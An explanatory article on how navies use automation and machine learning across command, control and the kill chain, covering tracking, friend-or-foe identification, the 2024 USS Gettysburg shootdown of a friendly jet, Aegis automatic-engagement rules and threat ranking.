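# AI in Military Command, Control and C4ISR: How Navies and Missile Forces Use and Depend on Machine Learning

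## What command, control and C4ISR are, and where machine learning enters

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over armed forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to do so. Warships have run much of it through computers since the 1960s. More recently, navies and missile forces have begun adding machine learning, which is software that engineers fit to data instead of writing its behaviour out as rules. They use it, or plan to, to detect objects in radar and camera feeds, identify them, propose targets and weapons, and guide missiles. Its effect depends a good deal on which job it takes over and how people or older programs did that job before.

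The US Department of Defense defines command and control (C2) as "authority and direction by a properly designated commander", exercised through the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures used to plan and direct a mission. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Command and Control*. *Command and Control Terms of Reference* (Coleman, 2022) defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. Coleman, a US Air Force colonel, adds that the people or systems exercising control often act for a commander without holding any authority of their own. C2 in this sense ranges from a president ordering a campaign to a controller choosing where to send the next group of fighters. A computer that pairs a fighter with a target is exercising control on behalf of an officer, who retains command.

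C4ISR adds communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance to command and control. In *C4ISR Set Up in Maritime Domain*, Agnihotri (2022) describes C4 as directing naval operations and ISR as supplying the picture of the sea on which those directions rest. The National Research Council's *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) lists the main ISR tasks as finding, fixing and tracking friendly and hostile forces and assessing damage to targets. Coleman objects to such acronyms. He argues that every military function needs communications and computers, and that grouping C2 with ISR hides the different skills and equipment each requires. This distinction matters for machine learning, because errors in a program that sorts satellite photographs can do very different kinds of harm from errors in one that proposes which missile to fire. C4ISR nevertheless remains the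 common name for the whole chain from sensor to decision.

Indian writers often use a longer form, C4I2SR, but disagree on what the second I stands for. Katoch (2013), a retired Indian general, uses the two I's for information and intelligence in *C4I2SR*, and a seminar report from CAPSS (2025), an Indian air-power institute, expands C4I2 the same way. Singh, answering a question for another Indian defence institute, takes them to mean intelligence and interoperability, the use of a common medium between different users. The difference matters little because Katoch also names interoperability as a key requirement, so the extra letter emphasises data sharing and adds no separate function.

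### Automation before machine learning

In the early 1950s sailors still plotted radar contacts by hand. Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* recounts how Commander Irvin McNally of the US Navy proposed in a 1955 paper to give that work to transistorised computers. Each ship was to process 1,000 tracks (running estimates of an object's position, motion and identity) at once, a figure the Navy later cut to 250. The computer would mark each track as friendly, hostile or unidentified, calculate how threatening it was, rank the threats and recommend a gun, missile system or interceptor aircraft for the worst of them. A radio link would show every ship in the group the same picture. McNally and his colleague Edward Svendsen meant the machine to aid human judgement and left the firing key to a person.

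The resulting Naval Tactical Data System began operating in the early 1960s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*. It is an ancestor of the modern combat system, the set of computers that connects a warship's sensors, displays and weapons. Aegis, in US service since the 1980s, is the best-known example. McNally and Svendsen insisted on general-purpose computers because they expected to change the programs constantly. The Navy is still trying to make combat software easier to change. *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023) reported an effort to separate this software from the hardware it runs on and to develop decision aids for a new Integrated Combat System.

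Ships began using computers to rank threats and recommend weapons about sixty years ago. Engineers wrote out every step the computers followed.

### Four kinds of software that share the name AI

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The term "AI" covers at least four techniques.

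Fixed rules are conditions that an engineer sets in advance. For example, a hypothetical rule might label a contact a probable missile if it flies towards the ship faster than 280 metres a second, stays below 100 metres, and gives no friendly reply. Anyone can read the rule and test each condition, but it is brittle, since it would miss a missile flying at 279 metres a second.

Mathematical optimisation searches for the best choice under a stated goal. Suppose one missile approaches from the north and another from the south. A destroyer has a 0.8 chance of stopping the northern missile and a 0.7 chance of stopping the southern one; a frigate's chances are 0.7 and 0.3. A simple rule that assigns each missile in turn to the best available ship gives the northern missile to the destroyer and the southern one to the frigate, stopping an expected 1.1 missiles. Optimisation compares both pairings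 and finds that the reverse assignment stops an expected 1.4. This involves no learning, and the quality of the answer depends on the probabilities that someone supplied.

A learned classifier gets its parameters from examples. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the computer calculates a score z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where the x values are measurements such as speed and altitude, and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the b values until the probabilities match the labels on past cases as closely as possible. A deep neural network is trained on the same principle but has layers of weights, often millions in total. These let it work on raw images, but an officer has no short list of coefficients to inspect. Either kind of classifier can fail on a contact unlike anything in its training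 examples.

Large language models learn from text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets them summarize text and answer questions. Wood and colleagues write cautiously that such models "are advertised" to draft briefings and reports. The models' fluency is a hazard, and Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, warns against shipboard tools that compose plausible emergency procedures from training data instead of retrieving the approved manual. Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for a shipboard AI company, so his warning goes against his own industry's interest.

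Products combine these techniques. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, as using learned vision models to detect vehicles and structures, user-defined rules to trigger alerts, and a language interface to take questions in plain English. A false alert could start in any of these parts, and each would need a different repair.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person decides, and it can use any of the four techniques. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. One current example is the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine intelligence and manage targets.

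### One contact through the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Soldiers call it a chain because a break at any step stops the attack. The six stages in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a 2023 paper by Johnson, Green and colleagues from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides these stages into 28 functions and proposes a learning method for each.

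They scored eight methods +1, 0 or −1 on each of four questions: what kind of output the function needs, what training data exist for it, how much explanation the user requires, and how many input variables there are. Only four methods reached the final map, and all are fairly simple. They are logistic regression, which predicts a category; linear regression, which predicts a quantity; clustering, which groups similar data points without labels; and association, which extracts if-then patterns from large sets of records. Neural networks are not on the map. The team describes its scoring as subjective, and none of the four questions measures how often a method is wrong, so the map is a list of proposals to compare with what ships already do.

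In a hypothetical case, a destroyer's radar detects an object 200 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres a second, roughly an airliner's speed. If the object holds course, it will reach the ship in a little over thirteen minutes.

Detection means separating that echo from noise, waves and weather. Setting the detection threshold too low fills the screen with false contacts, and setting it too high misses faint objects. Operators of the early Naval Tactical Data System spotted the blip on a display by eye, marked it and sent its coordinates to the computer. Automation came soon after. ETHW's online history *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* describes a Royal Navy system from the same period that had a dedicated computer for automatic detection and tracking. ETHW's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System* says later versions of the SPS-49, for decades the US Navy's main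 long-range air-search radar, also had automatic detection and tracking. Johnson and colleagues propose adding clustering, which groups echoes with similar properties.

One radar echo gives only a position. McNally and Svendsen needed only ten binary digits for each coordinate, because the radars of the day were accurate to about one part in a thousand. To form a track, the computer must work out which later echoes belong to the same object, then estimate its course and speed from them. Conventional mathematics does this well in open sky but less well where many objects cross. Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks, is harder. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 speech in which John Phelan, the US Navy secretary, listed sensor fusion and targeting among the areas where AI was already delivering value, though his praise for his own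 programmes is weaker evidence than a published trial.

The track could still be an airliner or a bomber. The ship sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. A neutral aircraft, or a friendly one with faulty equipment, may also fail to answer, so watch officers compare the track with flight schedules, try the radio and check what radar the aircraft is using. Rule-based software tests its speed, altitude and heading against preset limits. Johnson and colleagues recommend logistic regression and association for this step. Wood and colleagues describe more ambitious deep-learning models that recognise aircraft and weapons in live sensor feeds and analyse radar and communications signals. Much of the difference comes from the input. Logistic regression suits a handful of measurements that another program has already extracted,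 whereas a single image holds far more numbers than anyone could weigh by hand.

Suppose the contact ignores radio warnings, descends and turns towards the ship, and the crew judges it hostile. At 60 kilometres it is four minutes away. Software ranks it against every other threat, typically by time to arrival and closest approach, and officers can override the ranking. The computer then recommends a weapon. Older systems already ranked threats and recommended weapons. ETHW's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* describes how, from the 1960s, converters passed high-priority targets from the ship's digital computers to its missile systems. Optimisation suits the choice of weapon well, as the two-ship example shows. Johnson and colleagues propose linear regression for urgency and ranking, and logistic regression or association for selecting the attack. A learned ranking could weigh more factors than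 an engineer would think to write down, but its makers would need records of real attacks, and few exist.

Before anyone fires, someone must confirm that the rules of engagement, the orders that say when a force may use its weapons, allow it. Johnson and colleagues assign association to this function too, but it looks like a poor match. Commanders write these orders down, so a fixed-rule check can follow their text. Association would instead extract patterns from past engagements, which would describe what crews did, and that may differ from what their orders permitted.

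Authorisation is also where the usual vocabulary of human control applies:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it.
- With a human out of the loop, no person approves the action or can stop it.

The firing key of the 1950s design put a human in the loop. Aegis also has a mode that engages automatically when a threat meets preset conditions, though the crew can intervene. The labels apply to one function at a time, so the same destroyer may form its tracks without human approval and still require the captain's approval to launch. They also don't specify how much time the person has or what information they receive. An officer who must approve a launch within ten seconds, based on a single coloured symbol, still counts as in the loop. Babick wants the accountable officers always to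 have final authority, and the Navy's plans for its fleet headquarters use similar language. In *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, Taylor (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza on software that would recommend courses of action and so augment the commander's ability to decide.

Once the missile leaves the ship, people have much less opportunity to use their judgement. The ship may send corrections on the way. Near the end of the flight, the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, finds the target, and fixed equations turn its measurements into steering commands. Machine learning could help the seeker recognise the intended target among other objects. Wood and colleagues discuss this "last mile targeting" for weapons that have only limited autonomy or lose contact with their operators.

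Damage assessment is the last step in the chain. The radar track may vanish, slow down or break into several pieces, and an operator has to judge whether the aircraft is destroyed or needs a second missile. Wrongly judging it destroyed lets the attacker through, while firing again unnecessarily uses up a missile the ship may need a minute later. Simple rules can flag a lost track or a sudden fall in speed. Johnson and colleagues scored methods for confirming an impact and gave clustering the full four points and neural networks −1, partly because the team held that the user must be able to see the reason for the answer.

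The record of the engagement can also serve as training data. Phelan said the Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit will let ships gather operational data and retrain AI models with it, turning them into "learning systems". The data must be labeled correctly. If the descending aircraft was an airliner in trouble but the log lists it as hostile, the next model will train on the crew's mistake as a correct answer.

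## Tracking and identification

A ship's computer first tracks an aircraft by working out which radar echoes come from it. Tracking rests mostly on mathematics from the 1960s and usually works well. The next step is identifying whose aircraft it is, which depends on coded radio replies, flight plans and judgement, and fails more often. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg successfully tracked two American fighters, but its crew mistook both for missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other.

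### From echoes to tracks

A radar measures where an object is, with some error, and measures again a few seconds later. Most tracking programs process these measurements with a Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, or with one of its descendants. The filter repeats three steps. It predicts where the object should be by now, given its last estimated position and speed. It compares that prediction with the new measurement. Then it updates the estimate by moving it part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement:

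new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple form, the gain K lies between 0 and 1. The program calculates it from the likely errors in the prediction and the radar measurement. The larger the prediction's likely error is compared with the radar's, the closer K is to 1 and the more closely the estimate follows the radar. A noisy radar and a steady target therefore give a K closer to 0.

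In the hypothetical example, a destroyer detects an aircraft at 200 kilometres, closing at 250 metres a second. Four seconds later the filter predicts a range of 199 kilometres, but the radar measures 199.3. If the prediction is typically off by 200 metres and the radar by 100, the filter squares these errors before comparing them. K, the weight given to the measurement, is therefore 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 10,000), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 199.24 kilometres. Its typical error is about 89 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the radar alone. The full version does this for position and speed in three dimensions at once. If the measured ranges keep exceeding the predicted ones, the filter also lowers its estimate of the aircraft's closing speed.

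The filter predicts as if the object will keep flying roughly as before, so its predictions are less accurate during turns. Engineers can add uncertainty to every prediction, which raises K and lets the track follow a turn, but makes it jitter in straight flight. They can also run several filters side by side, such as one for straight flight and another for turning, and give more weight to whichever has been predicting better. Neither method requires training data, though researchers have tried learning the right amount of uncertainty from recorded flights instead of setting it by hand.

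To track objects, the program must also work out which echo came from which object, a step called data association. It draws a gate around each predicted position, wider where the prediction is less certain, and ignores any detection outside it. If one detection remains, the match is easy. When two tracks could each match the same two detections, settling them one at a time can produce a poor overall result, just as assigning weapons one missile at a time did in the example of the destroyer and the frigate. Better programs compare the total error of every possible set of pairings. Others keep several explanations open until later echoes rule some out. This is often more accurate but takes a lot of computation, since ten unresolved crossings with two explanations each make 1,024 combinations.

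Association errors affect identification because the label "friendly" or "hostile" is attached to the track, and the radar doesn't measure it again with each echo. If a friendly fighter and a missile cross and the program swaps their tracks, the missile gets the "friendly" label. If the radar loses an aircraft for a minute, the next echo may start a new track with no label, and the crew has to identify the aircraft again.

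### Sharing measurements between ships

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres if it is more than about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar on an aircraft overhead can detect the missile from much further away.

US and allied warships usually share what they see over Link 16, a radio data link. For air surveillance, it mostly carries finished tracks. Each ship runs its own filter and sends the result, which takes little radio capacity. But the receiving ship gets an estimate without the measurements behind it, so it can count the same evidence twice if the estimate already includes data that the receiving ship reported earlier.

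In Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy network, each member sends its radar measurements and IFF replies to the others almost at once. All members run the same tracking software on the same data, so they should arrive at the same tracks. Combining these measurements also makes positions more accurate. A radar usually measures distance better than direction, and at 100 kilometres an error of a tenth of a degree puts an aircraft about 175 metres to one side. A second ship looking from the side can correct that error with its own distance measurement. The network also maintains a track when one ship loses it, and it can let a ship fire at a target that its own radar can't detect.

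CEC needs precise alignment because a small error in a ship's record of its own position or heading can make one aircraft appear as two. Since every ship runs the same software, one programming fault can also affect them all.

### How a ship recognises a friend

Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the main methods of identifying friendly aircraft in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The most important is Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly units can answer. According to Eyer, Gettysburg's missile system sends this challenge automatically before any launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. Aircraft with Link 16 also broadcast their own position and identity in a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message. Eyer also says CEC would have established the jet's identity independently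 of any other system. That probably overstates what CEC can do, because it can pass on an IFF reply that another ship or aircraft received, but some sensor or operator has to supply the identity first.

These methods can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because a friend with faulty equipment stays silent too. The strength of silence as evidence depends on how often friends fail to answer. If missiles never answer and one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to, silence multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friend by 100. If a fault on the ship loses half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles those odds. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat the evidence as fifty times stronger than it is.

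*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) recounts how a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. US investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working, while a British inquiry also faulted the classification criteria and the battery crew's lack of communications equipment. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that a deliberate pause could have allowed the crew to identify the aircraft correctly.

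### What learned classifiers can add

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a signal to an aircraft and identifies it by its reply. A learned classifier instead estimates what an object is from how it looks, sounds or moves, depending on the sensor.

A radar classifier can use a track's speed, altitude and turns, along with the strength and flicker of the echo. Propellers and engine blades also shift the echo's frequency slightly, which can help distinguish a drone from a bird. The radar has to dwell on the object long enough to measure these shifts, and a ship tracking many contacts may not have enough time.

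Neural networks can learn the shapes of aircraft and ships from infrared images, which record heat. But at long range a target may cover only a few pixels, and humid air weakens the signal. The same jet also looks different from behind, with its engines at full power, than from the front as it comes in to land.

Active sonar sends out sound and builds a picture from the echoes. A neural network can search that picture for objects shaped like mines and the shadows they cast on the seabed. Passive sonar only listens, and a classifier can learn the sound patterns that particular engines and propellers make.

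Ship-movement data come mainly from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which merchant ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. A model can learn the usual routes and flag a ship that stops, goes silent or appears to jump from one position to another. But crews can switch AIS off or send false positions, and a fishing boat following a shoal also leaves the usual routes. An unusual movement gives an analyst a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of hostile intent.

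Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, his dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, describes a 2025 study of AI for sonar operations in coastal waters. Vasankari, a former naval officer, and three colleagues applied computer vision to sonar images, but the model failed because the sensor data were poor. A better sensor or cleaner data might have changed the result, so the failure doesn't rule out learned sonar classification. Still, a model's score on clear images is a poor guide to how well it would work for a minehunter in murky conditions. Drawing on six publications, Vasankari concludes that the supply and quality of data limit military machine learning more than the choice of algorithm does.

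Engineers can train a missile classifier on simulated echoes to make up for the shortage of recorded attacks, but the classifier could then have trouble with real echoes. Vasankari ran into a similar problem in his work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A lack of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to transfer what the software had learned to real conditions.

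### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a ship and its network hold 1,000 tracks, of which 2 are hostile. A classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it flags 1.98 hostile tracks and 9.98 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged track is hostile is 1.98 ÷ 11.96, or about 17%.

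If the ship has a second source of equal quality and the crew acts only when both flag the same track, the benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

| Evidence | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| Two independent sources | 1.96 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Second source copies the first half the time | 1.97 | 5.04 | 28% |
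| Second source always copies the first | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |

A second source that copies the first in only half of cases still loses most of the benefit of having a second source. Two classifiers that use the same radar or are trained on the same recordings will often make the same mistakes. A radar and an infrared camera are more independent, although heavy rain can degrade both.

The starting proportion of hostile tracks matters just as much. A busy coast on a quiet day might have two in a thousand. If half the tracks around a ship were missiles, the same classifier would be right about 99% of the tracks it flagged. A crew that believes all its own aircraft have landed in effect assumes a higher proportion, because almost anything still flying towards the ship now looks hostile. If that belief is wrong, the crew can reason carefully from the displays and still misidentify a track.

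### The Gettysburg shootdown

The crew of Gettysburg held that belief on the night of the shootdown. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025 with many of the conclusions redacted. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. That evening the carrier had launched its first strike against Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this had surprised him. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 Greenwich time.

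The strike aircraft were back on the carrier before 22:00. Shukla writes that two air-defence patrols, some refuelling aircraft and an E-2D Hawkeye radar plane remained in the air, but Air Force Times reports that observers on Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Meanwhile, a new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the air battle. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know the IFF system was malfunctioning.

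Gettysburg then reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. Cruisers do this to protect the helicopter from the radar beam, but it can interrupt tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the cruiser fired, and that the radar on the Hawkeye, the ship's best backup, was also having problems.

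At 23:23, in Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks. They were F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land, but the ship's displays showed them as unknown and the crew took them for cruise missiles. About a minute later, the cruiser announced that it was engaging and fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet, which the captain judged to be self-defence. It fired at the second jet about 40 seconds later. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Gettysburg also tracked a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

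#### The faulty systems

The identification equipment had been failing for some time. According to Shukla, in the week before the shootdown the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day, when there should have been none. In the five hours before the shootdown, the IFF system failed and needed resetting five times, and the crew reported none of these failures to the strike group. The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, lists out-of-date IFF displays, missing Mode 5 information and IFF data that didn't correlate with CEC. The correlation problem sounds like a data association failure, in which a ship may receive an aircraft's reply but its software doesn't attach the reply to the right track.

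The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This seems inconsistent with its own account of the IFF malfunction and with the passages that TWZ quotes, which include faulty equipment among the circumstances that made the decision to fire wrong. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

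Eyer gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another had recognised the jet's radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. In his account, Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic-warfare reports were all getting stuck in the same part of the Aegis software. The published findings support what he wrote about the IFF faults, the trouble with PPLI and the reduced radar coverage. His account of the two operators needs more caution because it relies on unnamed sources. His claim that CEC was down altogether also needs caution, because Shukla lists it only as a system with known problems. If he is right about the software, several sources that should have served as checks on one another shared a single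 point of failure, as in the bottom row of the table.

#### Training and the decision to fire

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failings and doesn't mention the faulty equipment. It lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

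The training record supports this part of the explanation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike. Shukla writes that its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and that the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which ships and aircraft would hand targets over to each other.

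Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The equipment faults help explain the mistake, but this finding implies that the crew could have avoided it despite them.

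#### Would a learned classifier have helped?

The published accounts of the investigation describe radar, IFF, data links and Aegis software, but mention no machine-learning component. Conventional programs and human decisions can explain everything they report. The redactions leave some room for doubt, but there is no evidence that machine learning contributed to the error.

A classifier could have helped only if it received information that the crew lacked or overlooked. The track itself contained some of that information. According to Shukla, the first jet was flying at 300 knots and descending through 2,000 feet, whereas most anti-ship cruise missiles approach considerably faster and much lower. A classifier or a fixed rule using speed and altitude might have cast doubt on the missile label if the radar had held the new track long enough to measure both well.

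IFF data could have made a classifier worse. In training records from ships with working equipment, nearly every friendly aircraft replies, so the model would learn to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of a threat. It would then have made the same mistake as the new watch. To avoid this, the classifier would have needed the IFF fault log as an input and training examples of friendly aircraft recorded while the equipment was failing. It would also have needed any identifications made before the helicopter landed, matched to the tracks that appeared afterwards.

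The most useful fact Gettysburg lacked was that some of the carrier's aircraft hadn't landed yet. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. A program that listed aircraft that had launched but not landed, and sent that list to Gettysburg, would have contradicted the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed. It would need a reliable connection between the two ships but no machine learning.

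People would also have had to act on a correct label. Air Force Times reports that at 23:25 the strike group's staff lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and that someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

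## Choosing which threats to engage, and with what

Gettysburg fired about a minute after its radar picked up two approaching aircraft. Against a real cruise missile flying just above the waves, a crew may have no more time than that, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile for most of its flight. Navies therefore let computers rank threats, choose weapons and, under some conditions, fire them. This software mostly follows written rules or solves equations. In public sources, machine learning for these tasks appears mainly in research papers and requests to industry.

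### How long a ship has

A radar can see over the horizon to a distance, in kilometres, of about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the curve of the Earth and for the way normal air bends radar waves slightly downward. An antenna 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 84 seconds. At 850 metres a second it takes 30.

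Doubling the antenna's height to 30 metres adds less than 7 kilometres of detection range, or about eight seconds of warning against the faster missile. A radar aircraft at 7,000 metres can in principle detect the same missile from about 350 kilometres, but this helps the ship only if it receives the data in time.

The crew can't spend all of those seconds deciding, because the radar first has to confirm that the echo is real. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives four detections in seven looks as the usual requirement for a surveillance system. A rotating radar that looks once every four seconds needs at least twelve seconds to make four detections, and the faster missile covers 10 kilometres in that time.

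The interceptor then needs time to fly out. If the ship launches ten seconds after the faster missile appears, and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, the two meet about 9 kilometres from the ship. If the interceptor misses and the crew takes two seconds to see this, a second interceptor can still meet the missile about 4 kilometres out. If the ship waits ten seconds longer before its first launch, the first meeting comes at 4.4 kilometres and the second at 1.5, where debris from a successful hit might still strike the ship.

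Real conditions are often worse than the formula suggests. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, points out that turbulent air and cluttered coastlines can make a radar miss real contacts or show false ones.

### Rules for firing automatically

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, traces the automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes automatic modes in Aegis and the Army's Patriot for raids that would overwhelm their operators. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, can also select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

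On Aegis ships, the crew sets those conditions by writing if-then rules called "doctrine statements". According to Montgomery, the rules can test a track's position, course, speed, closest approach, identity and IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region, writes the statements and loads them into the computer. The crew should revise them when the ship moves to another region. If the crew has enabled automatic engagement, a track that meets the conditions can lead to a launch without further human action.

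The crew's rules can also affect which weapon the computer pairs with a threat. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification, describes doctrine that operators enter by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions. Captains make related choices in written orders. The Navy training slides *Battle Orders* advise them to set engagement criteria beforehand and decide how freely the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, may release weapons. Automatic engagement therefore still depends on human judgement, but people make that judgement hours or weeks earlier, about a kind of contact they expect to meet.

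Rules that look sensible separately can conflict. For example, one rule might call for engaging any unidentified aircraft flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, while another forbids engagement inside a corridor for returning aircraft. An unidentified missile flying that low and fast down the corridor would fall under both rules, and the outcome would depend on which takes precedence. With twenty rules, someone has to check 190 pairs. Montgomery interviewed operators and found that much of their distrust of Aegis came from not understanding how the rules interact.

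Official descriptions emphasise the automation. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls Aegis a total weapon system "from detection to kill", and NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships and combat systems, writes of automation that minimises dependence on operators. Montgomery reports that crews are more cautious and normally require deliberate human action before firing, both through the doctrine statements and through a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the launchers. The operators she interviewed had doubts about the system and also believed that a decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer.

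Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. She opens with an invented attack in which a destroyer's crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. Missile speeds support her concern, but her paper doesn't measure how crews compare with the automatic mode, and the radar's error rate is classified. Removing the human step would also speed up a mistaken shot. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* describes how a Patriot operator brought a battery to ready in April 2003, apparently without realising that it would then fire automatically.

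ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. Aegis is a partial exception, since crews can rewrite its engagement rules at sea. But they can't as easily change how the software resolves conflicts between rules, or fix a failure to match an IFF reply to the right track.

#### How sure the computer must be that something is there

A system that fires automatically must meet a stricter standard than one that only displays tracks, because an operator can ignore a false blip. The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2, which Thomas and colleagues helped develop for US aircraft carriers, links radars to short-range missiles and uses doctrine to decide on engagements. According to a reprinted Navy training manual, it can recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, fire. Thomas and colleagues write that false engagements must be "many,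 many years" apart.

SSDS turns this requirement into a score for each new track:

score = log₁₀(1 ÷ expected false tracks per hour)

One false track in ten years, or about 87,600 hours, gives a score of 4.9. If a track's score is too low for an automatic shot, SSDS waits for further detections and raises the score as they arrive. How much each detection adds depends on how easily a stray echo could have landed in the same place:

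probability of a false match = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

A is the size of the window in which the computer predicts the next echo will appear, G is the size of the region, and N is the number of echoes in that region per scan. With 20 echoes and a window one-thousandth the size of the region, the probability is about 2%. Heavy clutter raises this probability, so the computer needs more detections before it can fire. Accurate measurements of closing speed help it reject stray echoes, and SSDS can start a track on a fast inbound object from one to three detections instead of the usual four.

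The score only measures whether a real object is there, so a friendly jet coming in to land produces an excellent track. A system could go many years without firing at a false track and still shoot down a real aircraft it had misidentified.

### Ranking the threats

Threat evaluation means estimating which contacts could do the most harm, and how soon. The simplest measure of urgency is distance divided by closing speed. A drone 12 kilometres away and closing at 50 metres a second will arrive in four minutes, but a missile 20 kilometres away and closing at 850 metres a second will arrive in 24 seconds. Ranking by distance alone would put the drone first.

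The computer also estimates how close each contact will pass to the ship. A missile that will miss by 15 kilometres is a low priority for a ship defending itself, but it may be heading for the carrier that ship is supposed to protect. Somebody has to decide how much more the carrier is worth than a destroyer or a tanker, and the ranking of threats depends on that decision.

Constant re-ranking can make the computer switch weapons back and forth between two almost equally urgent threats, because small errors in their tracks change which one ranks higher. Thomas and colleagues made the SSDS filter that schedules engagements respond slowly to keep assignments stable, while a more responsive filter points the radar that guides the missile.

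### The weapon-assignment problem

Once each threat has a value, the computer can look for the assignment with the smallest expected loss. In a form that goes back to a paper by Alan Manne in the 1950s, the problem is to minimise

expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

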